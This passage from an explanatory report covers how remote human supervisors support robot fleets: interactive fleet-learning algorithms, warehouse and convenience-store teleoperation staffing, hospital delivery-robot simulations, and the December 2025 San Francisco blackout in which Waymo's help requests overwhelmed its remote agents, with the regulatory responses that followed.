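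The Jeffreys divergence also avoids a slow calculation. Software turns energies into probabilities by dividing by a total over all possible actions, which is hard to compute when a robot can move in endless ways. In the formula, ln(p ÷ q) is the difference between the action's two energies plus a constant that comes from these totals. The values of p and q each add up to 1, so the differences p − q add up to zero and the constant drops out. The software then only needs to compare energies for a sample of actions.

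Measuring uncertainty for 100 robots took about one second, roughly 340 times as long as with ordinary policies. That is fast enough for a robot that can pause while stocking shelves, but too slow to catch a fall.

### Stacking cubes with supervisors who disagree

Datta and colleagues tested the method, called IIFL, on 100 simulated arms that had to stack one cube on another. The ten supervisors were programs, divided into four groups that each gripped the cube differently. The robots stacked 26.7 cubes on average with IIFL, compared with 7.0 with ordinary policies and the older uncertainty ranking.

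The robots stacked none when supervisors were assigned at random, with the same energy-based policies and about as much human time. The policies did not learn during this test, so the difference between 26.7 and zero came from which robots got help and when. This fits Hoque and colleagues' results, in which random help worked well for training but was less useful for completing tasks at the time.

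A fleet that stacks about one cube for every four robots is still far from useful. When the supervisors had only two ways of gripping the cube, the gap was smaller, at 17.7 to 9.3, and it may not be reliable because results varied so much between runs.

In IIFL's physical test, four robot arms each had to push a block around an obstacle in the middle of the workspace. When both routes were equally long, one supervisor always pushed the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise.

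| Method | Tasks completed | Hard resets | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, resets only | 2.0 | 51.0 | – |
| Energy-based policy, resets only | 20.3 | 35.3 | – |
| Ordinary policy with uncertainty ranking | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

Much of the improvement came from the new kind of policy, which beat the old ranking method even without teleoperation. Adding teleoperation increased completed tasks by about 80 percent but did not reduce hard resets. Datta and colleagues think the trial was too short for the robots to learn to avoid collisions. In the simulated ANYmal task, IIFL also led to more falls than some alternatives, perhaps because the robots had learned to walk faster and more aggressively.

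Later researchers have mostly turned to diffusion policies, which start from random movements and refine them step by step, and can also represent several correct actions. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) uses the training error of such a policy as a request signal for a single robot. It scored 39 percent higher than earlier methods on a combined measure of catching failures and avoiding false alarms. Shen (2026), in *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision*, used the same signal to rank a fleet of simulated Allegro hands. The hands succeeded more often than they did with the original type of policy. Shen also found that recalibrating the threshold from the outcomes of past attempts kept requests closer to the budget.

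### Thresholds that loosen as robots improve

A fleet that does many kinds of work needs different thresholds for different tasks, and those thresholds have to change as the policy learns. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, built Sirius-Fleet for this purpose. Its world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show next, generates several possible near futures. One detector checks whether these resemble the moments before past human interventions, and another checks whether they are unlike anything in the training data. If either detector raises an alarm, a person starts watching and decides whether to take over.

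The system loosens its novelty threshold for tasks in which people rarely intervene and tightens it for the others. Over three rounds of work and retraining, the robots' success without help rose by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent on real arms. With help available, more than 95 percent of attempts succeeded. In the first round, a person had to watch every attempt because the detectors had no interventions to learn from.

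The rate of human intervention is a risky basis for this adjustment because it falls both when robots improve and when supervisors are too busy to notice trouble. After an understaffed week, the software could loosen its thresholds, and the next week's supervisors would get even fewer warnings. A company could guard against this by leaving out data from overloaded shifts. Liu and colleagues tested the system with only five operators and on slow tasks in which errors are easy to correct, so we can't tell from their results how often the software would wrongly loosen its thresholds.

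Sirius-Fleet decides when a robot should ask for help but does not rank robots when several ask at once. *ARMADA* (2025) adds a simple allocation step for real robots, sending an idle operator to a robot when the system detects a failure. Compared with methods that need full-time supervision, its success rate rose more than fourfold and people intervened less than half as much.

### Whether output per minute of help protects people

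Maximizing the return on human effort protects people only when accidents also reduce output. A fall lowers the score because work is lost and the reset takes time, but the score does not include any injury or damage.

Suppose two allocation rules each use 10,000 steps of help in a fleet of 100 robots and ten supervisors. The first completes 1,000 tasks with 20 accidents, and the second completes 1,050 with 60. The second has the better return, 1.04 to 0.99. If the company subtracted a penalty for each accident, the first would have the better return whenever the penalty exceeded 1.25 completed tasks. Almost any company would consider an accident near a person worse than that, but the formula doesn't account for accidents unless the company adds the penalty.

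Even with a penalty for accidents, enough extra output can offset extra accidents. A stricter approach would set a maximum accident rate and compare the return on human effort only among rules that stay below it. Hoque and colleagues did not test their alternative goal of minimising faults, and their definition of a fault would need more detail, since it would count a dropped cushion the same as a dropped kettle.

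In the experiments, productivity and safety often improved together. C.U.R. raised output and reduced falls in both walking tasks. They did not improve together when robots could get more done by taking more risks, as with the ANYmals under IIFL, or when resets gave unreliable robots more chances to fail, as with the hands under C.U.R.

The objective also discourages robots from stopping while they wait for help. In Hoque and colleagues' model, an uncertain robot without a supervisor keeps moving. If it stopped in a safe state instead, it would complete fewer tasks for the same amount of help, and its fleet would score lower unless the pauses prevented enough faults to make up for the lost time.

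For work around people, a company could keep Fleet-DAgger's procedure but change the order in which robots get help. In the five-robot example, supervisor 2 would help robot D, which is about to fall, before robot A, which is already on the floor and can stay there if nobody is near it. This order depends much more on the risk estimate. On the cube task, that estimate started from only 47 examples of a drop, and dangerous accidents in a home are probably even rarer.

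## Remote supervisors for warehouse, shop and hospital robots

Plus One Robotics sells vision software for robot arms that pick parcels. Hoque and colleagues listed it among the companies that use remote supervisors. It calls its supervisors crew chiefs, and they usually need only a few seconds to help a robot.

A robot requests help when its software isn't confident enough about which parcel to pick next. The crew chief sees what the robot sees and tells it which one to take, as Plus One Robotics' chief executive, Erik Nieves, explains in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*. In a simpler case from the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a beep sounds, a picture of an empty tote appears on the screen, the crew chief clicks "Empty", and the robot moves on to the next tote.

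A request takes about 10 seconds on average, according to Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*. Sending the picture takes about 4 seconds, and the crew chief takes the other 6 to choose a parcel and mark its outline. More than 95 percent of these choices work at the first attempt. Before the company offered remote help, somebody had to walk to the robot, which took minutes. All these figures come from the vendor.

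Plus One Robotics' product page, *Yonder*, says one crew chief can handle many systems but gives no ratio. The crew chief in the other account mentions controlling "20 or more robots" at once, without saying whether all of them are working. If 20 are working and each session takes 6 seconds, one person can keep up only if each robot requests help no more than once every two minutes. Nieves says the arms have to make at least 25 picks a minute. At that speed, the limit is one request in 50 picks, or about one in 71 to keep the crew chief below the 70 percent workload at which operators in older studies began to do worse. Plus One's accounts don't give the actual request rate.

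Nieves sees two ways for a crew chief to cover more robots, which correspond to the two terms in Olsen and Goodrich's formula. Sessions could get shorter, but he doesn't expect them to fall much below six seconds. The robots could also need help less often, so Plus One trains its software on what the crew chiefs do. Unlike Fleet-DAgger, it deliberately leaves some sessions out of the training. For example, a session with a burst box might teach the robot to put the loose contents on the conveyor, but the sorting machines can only handle whole parcels.

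Plus One has also tried having AI answer some of the requests. With Google DeepMind and the consultancy 66degrees, it collected 6,000 examples of crew chiefs' choices and built a system that picks the next parcel from a picture. Experienced crew chiefs found about 80 percent of its choices acceptable. Its average response time ranged from 3 to 7 seconds across tests, but some answers took as long as 22 seconds. The company decided against letting the system answer on its own and is considering using it to suggest parcels to the crew chiefs.

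Crew chiefs also notice faults that no robot has reported. Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* gives the example of a torn suction cup, which a crew chief may spot before anyone at the warehouse does. If AI answered most requests, people would look at the robots less often and might miss more of these faults.

Nieves said in an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2025) that warehouses with this kind of help can handle spikes in volume without hiring temporary workers. But more parcels also mean more requests, which the remote team must have time to answer. If the same crew chiefs serve several warehouses that all get busy before Christmas, the extra requests will come at the same time.

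Remote help of this kind is older than Plus One's service. In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that the company Kindred had six "pilots" who controlled the grippers of robots in warehouses around North America, while software did the sorting and positioned the arms. Demand for the pilots' time was growing as the company expanded.

Amazon and Nimble, the other two warehouse companies that Hoque and colleagues named, disclose less. In its company description in Built In's *Nimble Robotics*, Nimble promises "human-in-the-loop supervision" and unmatched reliability but gives no figures for either. Amazon describes help from people on site. At one California warehouse, 25 to 30 people per shift wear vests that signal their position to the robots. When an item falls onto the robots' floor, one of them walks in to fetch it, and nearby robots slow down or take another route.

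### Drinks robots in Japan with operators in Manila

The Tokyo company Telexistence makes a robot that restocks drinks from behind the refrigerated shelves of convenience stores. If it drops, knocks over or misplaces a drink, a remote operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and takes control, according to The Robot Report. This teleoperation takes much longer than clicking on a picture.

The operators work in Manila for Astro Robotics. There are around 60 of them and more than 300 stores, according to a report by the news site Rest of World quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, citing the same report, says each operator supervises up to 50 robots and steps in about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time. The robots work without help 96 percent of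 the time.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Fifty sessions of five minutes would take 250 minutes, about half the shift. But if 50 robots were all working and each needed help 4 percent of the time, they would need 960 minutes of help, twice the length of the shift. An operator giving 250 minutes of help could cover only about 13 such robots.

The size of the workforce suggests a similar number. If the 60 operators work in three equal shifts, 20 are on duty at a time, or one for about every 15 stores, and days off would reduce the number on duty further. Fifty is therefore probably a maximum, and it may include idle robots, since Holistic News doesn't say whether they count.

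The 4 percent might instead be a share of drinks, since Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* says only that the robots falter about 4 percent of the time. If so, the mismatch would be worse. NVIDIA, whose chips the system uses, reports a higher success rate, over 98 percent, and says a busy store needs over 1,000 drinks a day. Even at a 2 percent failure rate, 50 robots at such stores would fail about 330 times in eight hours, far more than the 50 sessions an operator handles.

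At the lower ratio of 15 robots per operator, each robot would get about ten sessions a day, or up to 50 minutes of help. The Robot Report says each robot replaces one to three hours of work a day in the store. With that much help, much of the saving could come from the difference in wages, since operators in Manila earn about $250 to $315 a month, according to Outsource Accelerator.

Switching between robots may be harder with headsets than with screens. Rowel Atienza, a machine-learning professor at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that putting on a headset repeatedly can be exhausting and that the sudden change of surroundings can cause accidents. An operator with 50 sessions a shift would make that change about every ten minutes.

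Astro Robotics had just over 30 operators in December 2023 (Manila Bulletin, *Transforming work*, 2023), about half the later number. The service is about to grow further. In November 2026, Telexistence (2026) announced that it would start installing its robots in FamilyMart stores across Japan in January 2027. FamilyMart told J-CAST ニュース that the robots would go to stores that want them (*ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で*, 2026).

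FamilyMart has about 16,000 stores in Japan. If a tenth of them took one robot each, Telexistence would need 32 operators on duty with 50 robots per operator, or 107 with 15 robots per operator. In its announcement, the company gives no ratio but says the robots will need less help over time because it trains its software on the recorded sessions.

Staffing ratios also leave out help from people in the store. The Robot Report says that remote operators resolve problems without involving store staff. But *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) quotes an anonymous commenter who had worked with the robot and complained that it "bugs out a lot" and that each fault meant using an iPad or calling someone. One online comment is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a company that counts only its remote sessions would miss this work.

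### What a minute of waiting costs

When a picking arm stops, the company mostly loses output. At 25 picks a minute, the arm loses about four picks during an average request to Plus One, and would lose 75 if someone had to walk three minutes to reach it. The arm usually works behind a fence and holds nothing heavier than a parcel, so it can stay where it is until help arrives.

Some faults can be handled without a remote supervisor, so the arm doesn't have to wait. In a system that Plus One built for DHL, when an arm picks up two parcels by mistake, the conveyor runs backwards and drops both into a bin. An employee sorts them out later while the arm keeps picking. This protects the warehouse against a surge better than a faster supervisor would, because these faults never join the queue for remote help.

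The drinks robot can wait even longer. A store that needs 1,000 drinks a day needs one every 86 seconds on average, so a five-minute delay puts the robot three or four drinks behind. Customers will notice only if the shelf was already nearly empty when the delay began.

A mobile robot that stops in a shared aisle can block other robots and people, including anyone who needs the aisle as a way out in an emergency. If another robot enters a narrow aisle every 30 seconds, ten will be stuck behind the stopped one after five minutes. If each of them then requests help because its path is blocked, one fault has produced eleven requests, and a supervisor who takes them in the wrong order may spend several minutes on robots that have nothing wrong with them. The software should therefore detect that the requests have a common cause and show the supervisor the robot at the front.

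Forklifts are more dangerous because stopping doesn't always make them safe. *No Hardhat Required*, which summarises a report in Wired, describes companies that pair partly autonomous warehouse vehicles with remote operators for tasks the vehicles can't do alone. A forklift that stops with a pallet halfway into a high rack is holding a heavy load above the floor, and it may have to move to put the load down. A mistaken command could drop the load on someone. Supervisors who help both forklifts and picking arms should usually help the forklifts first, even if a stopped arm loses more output per minute.

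None of these accounts reports an injury or a blocked aisle caused by late or mistaken remote help, but this is weak evidence of safety because many of them come from the vendors and none is an accident record. Atienza warns of possible accidents involving the operators' headsets, and the commenter in Master Blaster's article said that people could trip on the drinks robot's floor rails.

### Hospital robots that need help at both ends

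In hospitals, late deliveries can matter more than lost output, and the people who help the robots usually have other work. Two simulations from 2026 show how serious these problems can be. In both, on-site staff load, unload and clean the robots. A remote supervisor couldn't do any of these tasks, so the results apply to remote help only by analogy.

The first simulation in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) used 33,079 transport requests from a university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. The records give the time and route of each request but not what staff carried or how urgent it was, so Siwek and Świetlicka assumed that 84 percent were specimens, each with a 25-minute deadline.

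The study compared a team of human transporters with the same team plus one, two or four robots. Two transporters were on duty at night, eight by day and seven in the evening. Each robot delivery needed a transporter at both ends and about two minutes of coordination, and most also needed two minutes of cleaning. One in 50 robot deliveries failed, and each failure took a transporter another 12 minutes on average. The results below are averages of 30 simulated months under the study's main dispatch rule.

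| Robots | All requests late | Urgent requests late | Staff minutes spent on robots per day, per 100 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.60% | 3.79% | 0 |
| 1 | 6.83% | 4.21% | 29 |
| 2 | 6.98% | 4.62% | 56 |
| 4 | 7.42% | 5.44% | 100 |

Every robot fleet made deliveries later than the staff alone did. A simpler rule gave a similar result, with 96 minutes of staff time for four robots. The simulated hospital had 200 beds, so four robots took more than three hours of staff time a day. With two robots, transporters had slightly fewer breaks of at least ten minutes between deliveries than with none.

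The dispatch rule helps explain the delays. It sent a robot only when every transporter was busy, so the robot had to wait for one of them to load it. With two robots, requests for staff help waited an average of 1.9 minutes. The rule checked whether a robot could meet the deadline, but its estimate left out this wait.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The first model left out the time transporters spend travelling between jobs. Siwek and Świetlicka added it in a later version, which had two robots and many more transporters. With two lifts, the main rule's effect on lateness ranged from a decrease of 0.16 percentage points to an increase of 1.36 points, depending on the scenario. The number of lifts mattered far more. In one scenario without robots, going from two lifts to four cut late requests from 55 to 3 percent. The study is therefore weak evidence that robots would slow down a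 particular hospital, but better evidence that a fleet's benefit can disappear when the help it needs is counted.

### Forecasting the queue before sending a robot

A dispatcher could avoid some of these delays by predicting when staff will be free. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) tested this in a second simulation with the same hospital records, two robots and 62 transporters spread over three shifts. The simulation now assumed that 40 percent of requests involved urgent specimens. In some versions, ward and laboratory workers also helped the robots.

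When a request arrives, the software forecasts what would happen if a human transporter took it and if each idle robot did. The forecast includes the time staff would spend on the robot and the resulting delay to every other job in the queue. The software chooses the option with the least total lateness, counting each minute of lateness on an urgent request four times. It breaks ties by comparing how quickly all the jobs would be done, and the request then usually goes to a person because robots are slower.

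The next table compares this forecast with other rules, using results averaged over 18 combinations of staff availability, sources of help and reporting delays. Lateness is in minutes per request, and urgent requests again count four times. The fourth column shows the carrying time robots saved minus the time staff spent helping them.

| Dispatch rule | Robot deliveries per day | Calls for staff help per day | Staff minutes saved per day | Lateness |
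|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Forecast, but only if staff are free | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Forecast that includes staff help | 2.6 | 6.5 | 12 | 1.08 |
| Forecast that ignores staff help | 6.6 | 16.5 | 31 | 1.24 |
| No forecast, robot if staff are free at both ends | 40.8 | 100.0 | 205 | 1.80 |

Lateness was lower when staff help was forecast than when it was ignored, but the hospital still did best without robots. Much of the improvement came from sending fewer robots. A rule that sent about as few at random had a lateness of 1.12, nearly as good as the forecast's 1.08.

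Including staff help in the forecast did improve the choice of deliveries in one respect. Siwek and Świetlicka also limited the forecast that ignored staff help to the same small number of deliveries, which gave a lateness of 1.17. That version tended to assign urgent specimens to robots when all the transporters were busy, because it predicted that robots would save the most time then. When only transporters helped the robots, 96 percent of its robot deliveries arrived late.

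Even with the better forecast, robots often needed help when people were busy. When robots depended on transporters for some or all of their help, 46 percent of robot deliveries started while no transporter was free, compared with 18 percent under the random rule. People took an average of 6.3 minutes to reach a robot and start helping. Siwek and Świetlicka then let a robot leave only if someone was free to load it and someone was free to receive the delivery. This roughly halved the calls for help and brought lateness close to that of people working without robots.

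A company with remote supervisors could use a similar condition, holding back a robot's next difficult job while all supervisors are busy, much as Zoox makes robotaxis unavailable when its staff can't keep up. Robots do less work under such a condition. In the hospital, it cut the staff time saved from 12 minutes a day to 7.

A hospital might also have reason to use robots more and accept later linen deliveries, since the rule without a forecast saved more than three hours of staff time a day. It would have to keep urgent specimens off the robots, though, and the staff who are short of time don't always gain the time saved. When transporters did all the helping, the forecast that ignored staff help nominally saved 31 minutes a day but took 11 more minutes from the transporters' other duties than deliveries by people alone did, because the calls for help came at bad times.

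Robots were least useful where staff were scarce. When workers were available at least 60 percent of the time, robots used with the forecast that included staff help did about as well as people alone. When workers were available only 20 percent of the time, lateness was 23 percent higher with robots than with people alone. When Siwek and Świetlicka cut the number of transporters from 62 to 44 in a separate test, the robots' disadvantage more than doubled. A hospital that buys robots because it can't find enough transporters could therefore end up with later deliveries, unless the robots need much less help from its existing transporters.

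## When hundreds of robotaxis asked at once, December 2025

A company can hold robots back while its supervisors are busy, as in the hospital simulation, but only if it notices in time that the queue is growing. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent more help requests than its remote staff could answer. Cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and Waymo suspended service that evening. This is the best-documented case of a surge overwhelming a fleet's supervisors, because state regulators and the city both demanded an explanation.

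### Waiting for confirmation at dark traffic lights

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, that it designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo said the answer usually comes promptly.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller outages. But the number of requests depends on both how many lights are dark and how many of its cars pass each one. If both grow tenfold, a rule that sends a fixed share of crossings to a human produces a hundred times as many requests.

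The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, the city's record in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and a Mission Local news report (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
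| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |
| Shortly after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension |
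| Sunday afternoon | Waymo says its cars are back on the roads |

Waymo doesn't explain why requests rose so sharply five hours into the outage. Suspending rides didn't end the problem, because empty cars could still block streets. Cars already on the road had to get through traffic and intersections with dark traffic lights before they could park or return to a depot.

Some of the cars were also blocking each other. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He suspects that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but hasn't published how its software ordered the requests that evening.

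### Stops, cars and retrievals

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 stoppages, an average of just under two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

Some reports have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. For example, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is nearly twice as many as were in the area.

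According to Waymo, more than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. That means at most 63 retrievals, which is consistent with the transportation authority's count of at least 63. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo says dark traffic lights did not cause all of the stops. Congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or an ordinary wait behind another vehicle may have caused some of them. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been about one stop for every four successful crossings, but the true rate was probably lower.

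The 96 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 40. Waymo hasn't published how long the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a public conference on January 9, the company declined to give even the number of stops. Waymo disclosed that number three weeks later.

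The published figures also don't fully explain the backlog. If all 1,593 stops had happened within two hours and each had taken an agent one minute, about 13 agents could have kept up. At five minutes each, about 66 could have. Either there were many more requests than long stops, or the sessions were much longer than usual, or only a small share of the agents could take the requests. Regulators would need the number of requests, the session lengths and the number of eligible agents to tell which.

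### An ambulance and a hotline

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked a city transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

In the most serious delay, an ambulance that the city dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city does not say what happened to the patient.

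At 5:32 pm, as firefighters headed to another fire, the city messaged driverless-car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire units anyway. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold at 5:53.

Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers should have been able to use the hotline to get a car moved when remote advice failed, but the blackout overloaded both services at once. They also had less time to wait than usual because emergency calls were about 40 percent above the daily average.

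SFMTA cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. It also says staff were too busy to record every incident, so its count is probably too low. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo hasn't said how many agents were on duty that evening. The February 2026 ratio of 43 cars to each of its 70 agents is based on the whole fleet, including many cars that would have been charging, parked or under repair at any given time.

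The number of cars on the road per agent can be roughly estimated from the distance they travel. Waymo says its cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour averaged over day and night. If a working car averages 15 to 20 miles per hour, between 1,200 and 1,600 cars are on the road at a time, or about 17 to 23 per agent. The number would be higher on a busy evening and lower before dawn.

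Even this ratio overstates how much help is available in one city. The 70 agents serve every city where Waymo operates, and some requests need an agent with special certification. Only a team based in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and arranging towing. If all 70 had worked only on the blackout, they could still have helped just 8 percent of the 829 cars at once.

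In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says it plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage. This should work on an ordinary Saturday, but records of past Saturdays are a poor guide to how many requests will arrive during a blackout. Waymo also says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to and that it will adjust staffing accordingly. If it hires fewer agents per car, waits could stay short on ordinary days while the fleet became more vulnerable to a surge in requests.

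Waymo has four support centres, two in the United States and two in the Philippines, and software moves work to another centre if one fails. This protects the service when a centre loses power, but it doesn't add supervisors when hundreds of cars need help at once.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The February figures are also out of date, since Waymo served six American cities at that time and was deploying cars in 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

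### What the Markey inquiry found

Six weeks after the blackout, Senator Markey opened an inquiry and asked seven companies how often their cars needed remote help. None of them would say. Motional disclosed only that the share of its remote sessions about unusual stationary obstacles fell from 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent. The mix of problems changed, but we can't tell from these figures whether the cars asked for help less often.

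The companies were more open about network delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the supervisor. The figures below, from a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, are one-way delays in milliseconds. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | – |
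| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to supervisor | 300 | – |
| Motional, supervisor to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

When many cars request help at once, the wait for a free human matters more than network delay. A two-minute stop lasts 480 times as long as the 250-millisecond delay to Waymo's centres abroad. Markey had asked Waymo for the average and worst-case time from a car's request until a human begins to help, which includes time spent in the queue. Waymo gave only the average, a few seconds, although it had reported the blackout's long waits to California regulators less than three weeks earlier.

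### A quick answer that was wrong

A fast response helps only if it is correct. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and is preliminary, as the investigation is still under way.

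Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driver's licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad doesn't explain the error. A slow connection also seems an unlikely cause, since the car had been standing still and the bus's signals were still active when the car drove past. The agent may have misread the scene, but investigators have not yet determined the cause.

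Companies say that their cars can reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it, but much less plausible when the car requests help because it can't interpret the scene. It then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In Austin, the car was already waiting safely, and the supervisor's answer ended the wait.

Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. If managers pressed agents to save a few seconds per request during a surge, the agents could make more mistakes of this kind. Neither Waymo nor the city has published how often agents gave wrong answers during the blackout.

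### A failure of management or of design

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The timeline largely supports him. Waymo waited about 55 minutes to suspend service after requests rose far above normal, and the ambulance met the disabled car during that time. It is less clear that Waymo should have suspended service at noon, because its cars were still coping with the dark traffic lights. Suspending service at every small outage would strand passengers for little benefit.

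The design of the cars also contributed. Managers could have put fewer cars on the road, but the cars blocked intersections because their software made them wait there for an answer. Smith argues that a system that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as able to drive without human backup. The same shortage of agents would have done far less harm if the cars had been able to cross the intersection or pull over before asking for help.

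Waymo's main technical changes address both problems. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer confirmation requests. Waymo told the city that it had created a way to prioritize operational problems and given hotline staff more training. At the hearing, its representative Sam Cooper conceded that the company "did not perform well", as reported in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

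Reducing requests works better than hiring, since extra supervisors help little in a surge. But the alert is triggered by requests, so on December 20 it might not have warned anyone until about 5 pm. An alert based on the dark traffic lights could have come around noon. Marking a region also lets cars cross more intersections without a human check. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that this is safe, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them a human had confirmed.

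The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet. It wants companies to consult local agencies on these plans, rehearse them together and update them when fleets or service areas grow. It also wants the number, length and location of stops to be public. This demand seems especially reasonable, because without the data the city can't check whether Waymo's changes have worked.

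In iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the fan-out formula that includes waiting times, called for federal rules on remote operations and backup staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help if a support centre failed, but much less in a citywide surge of requests.

### New rules and repeat events in 2026

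In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

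These rules would have made the 53-minute hotline call a violation. They are less likely to prevent the original backlog, because the 30-second limit covers calls from first responders, not requests from cars. A company can also direct its fleet to leave an area within two minutes even if some of its cars cannot move. The department's new power to limit a company's fleet size, which CDLLife describes, could do more to prevent a backlog if officials used it to keep each fleet no larger than its remote staff can support.

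The Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on the city's demands. In September, Commissioner Baker proposed changes to exemptions, permits, airport service and other matters in *Track 1A Decision* (2026), but the proposal has no section on stoppages or emergency plans.

Fleets have also stalled for other reasons. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). One of them, stuck on a ring road with trucks speeding past, said he couldn't reach anyone with the car's emergency button. His calls from the rear-seat screen kept getting cut off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.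 In San Francisco, the city's dispatchers had struggled to reach the robotaxi company there.

On July 4, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. More remote agents could not have moved a car with an empty battery. Several Waymo cars also stalled in November when heavy rain flooded the city's streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Neither account attributes the problems to slow remote help, so these events don't show that Waymo's changes failed. But marking blackouts protects against only one of the causes that can stop many cars at once.

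### Shared causes inside buildings

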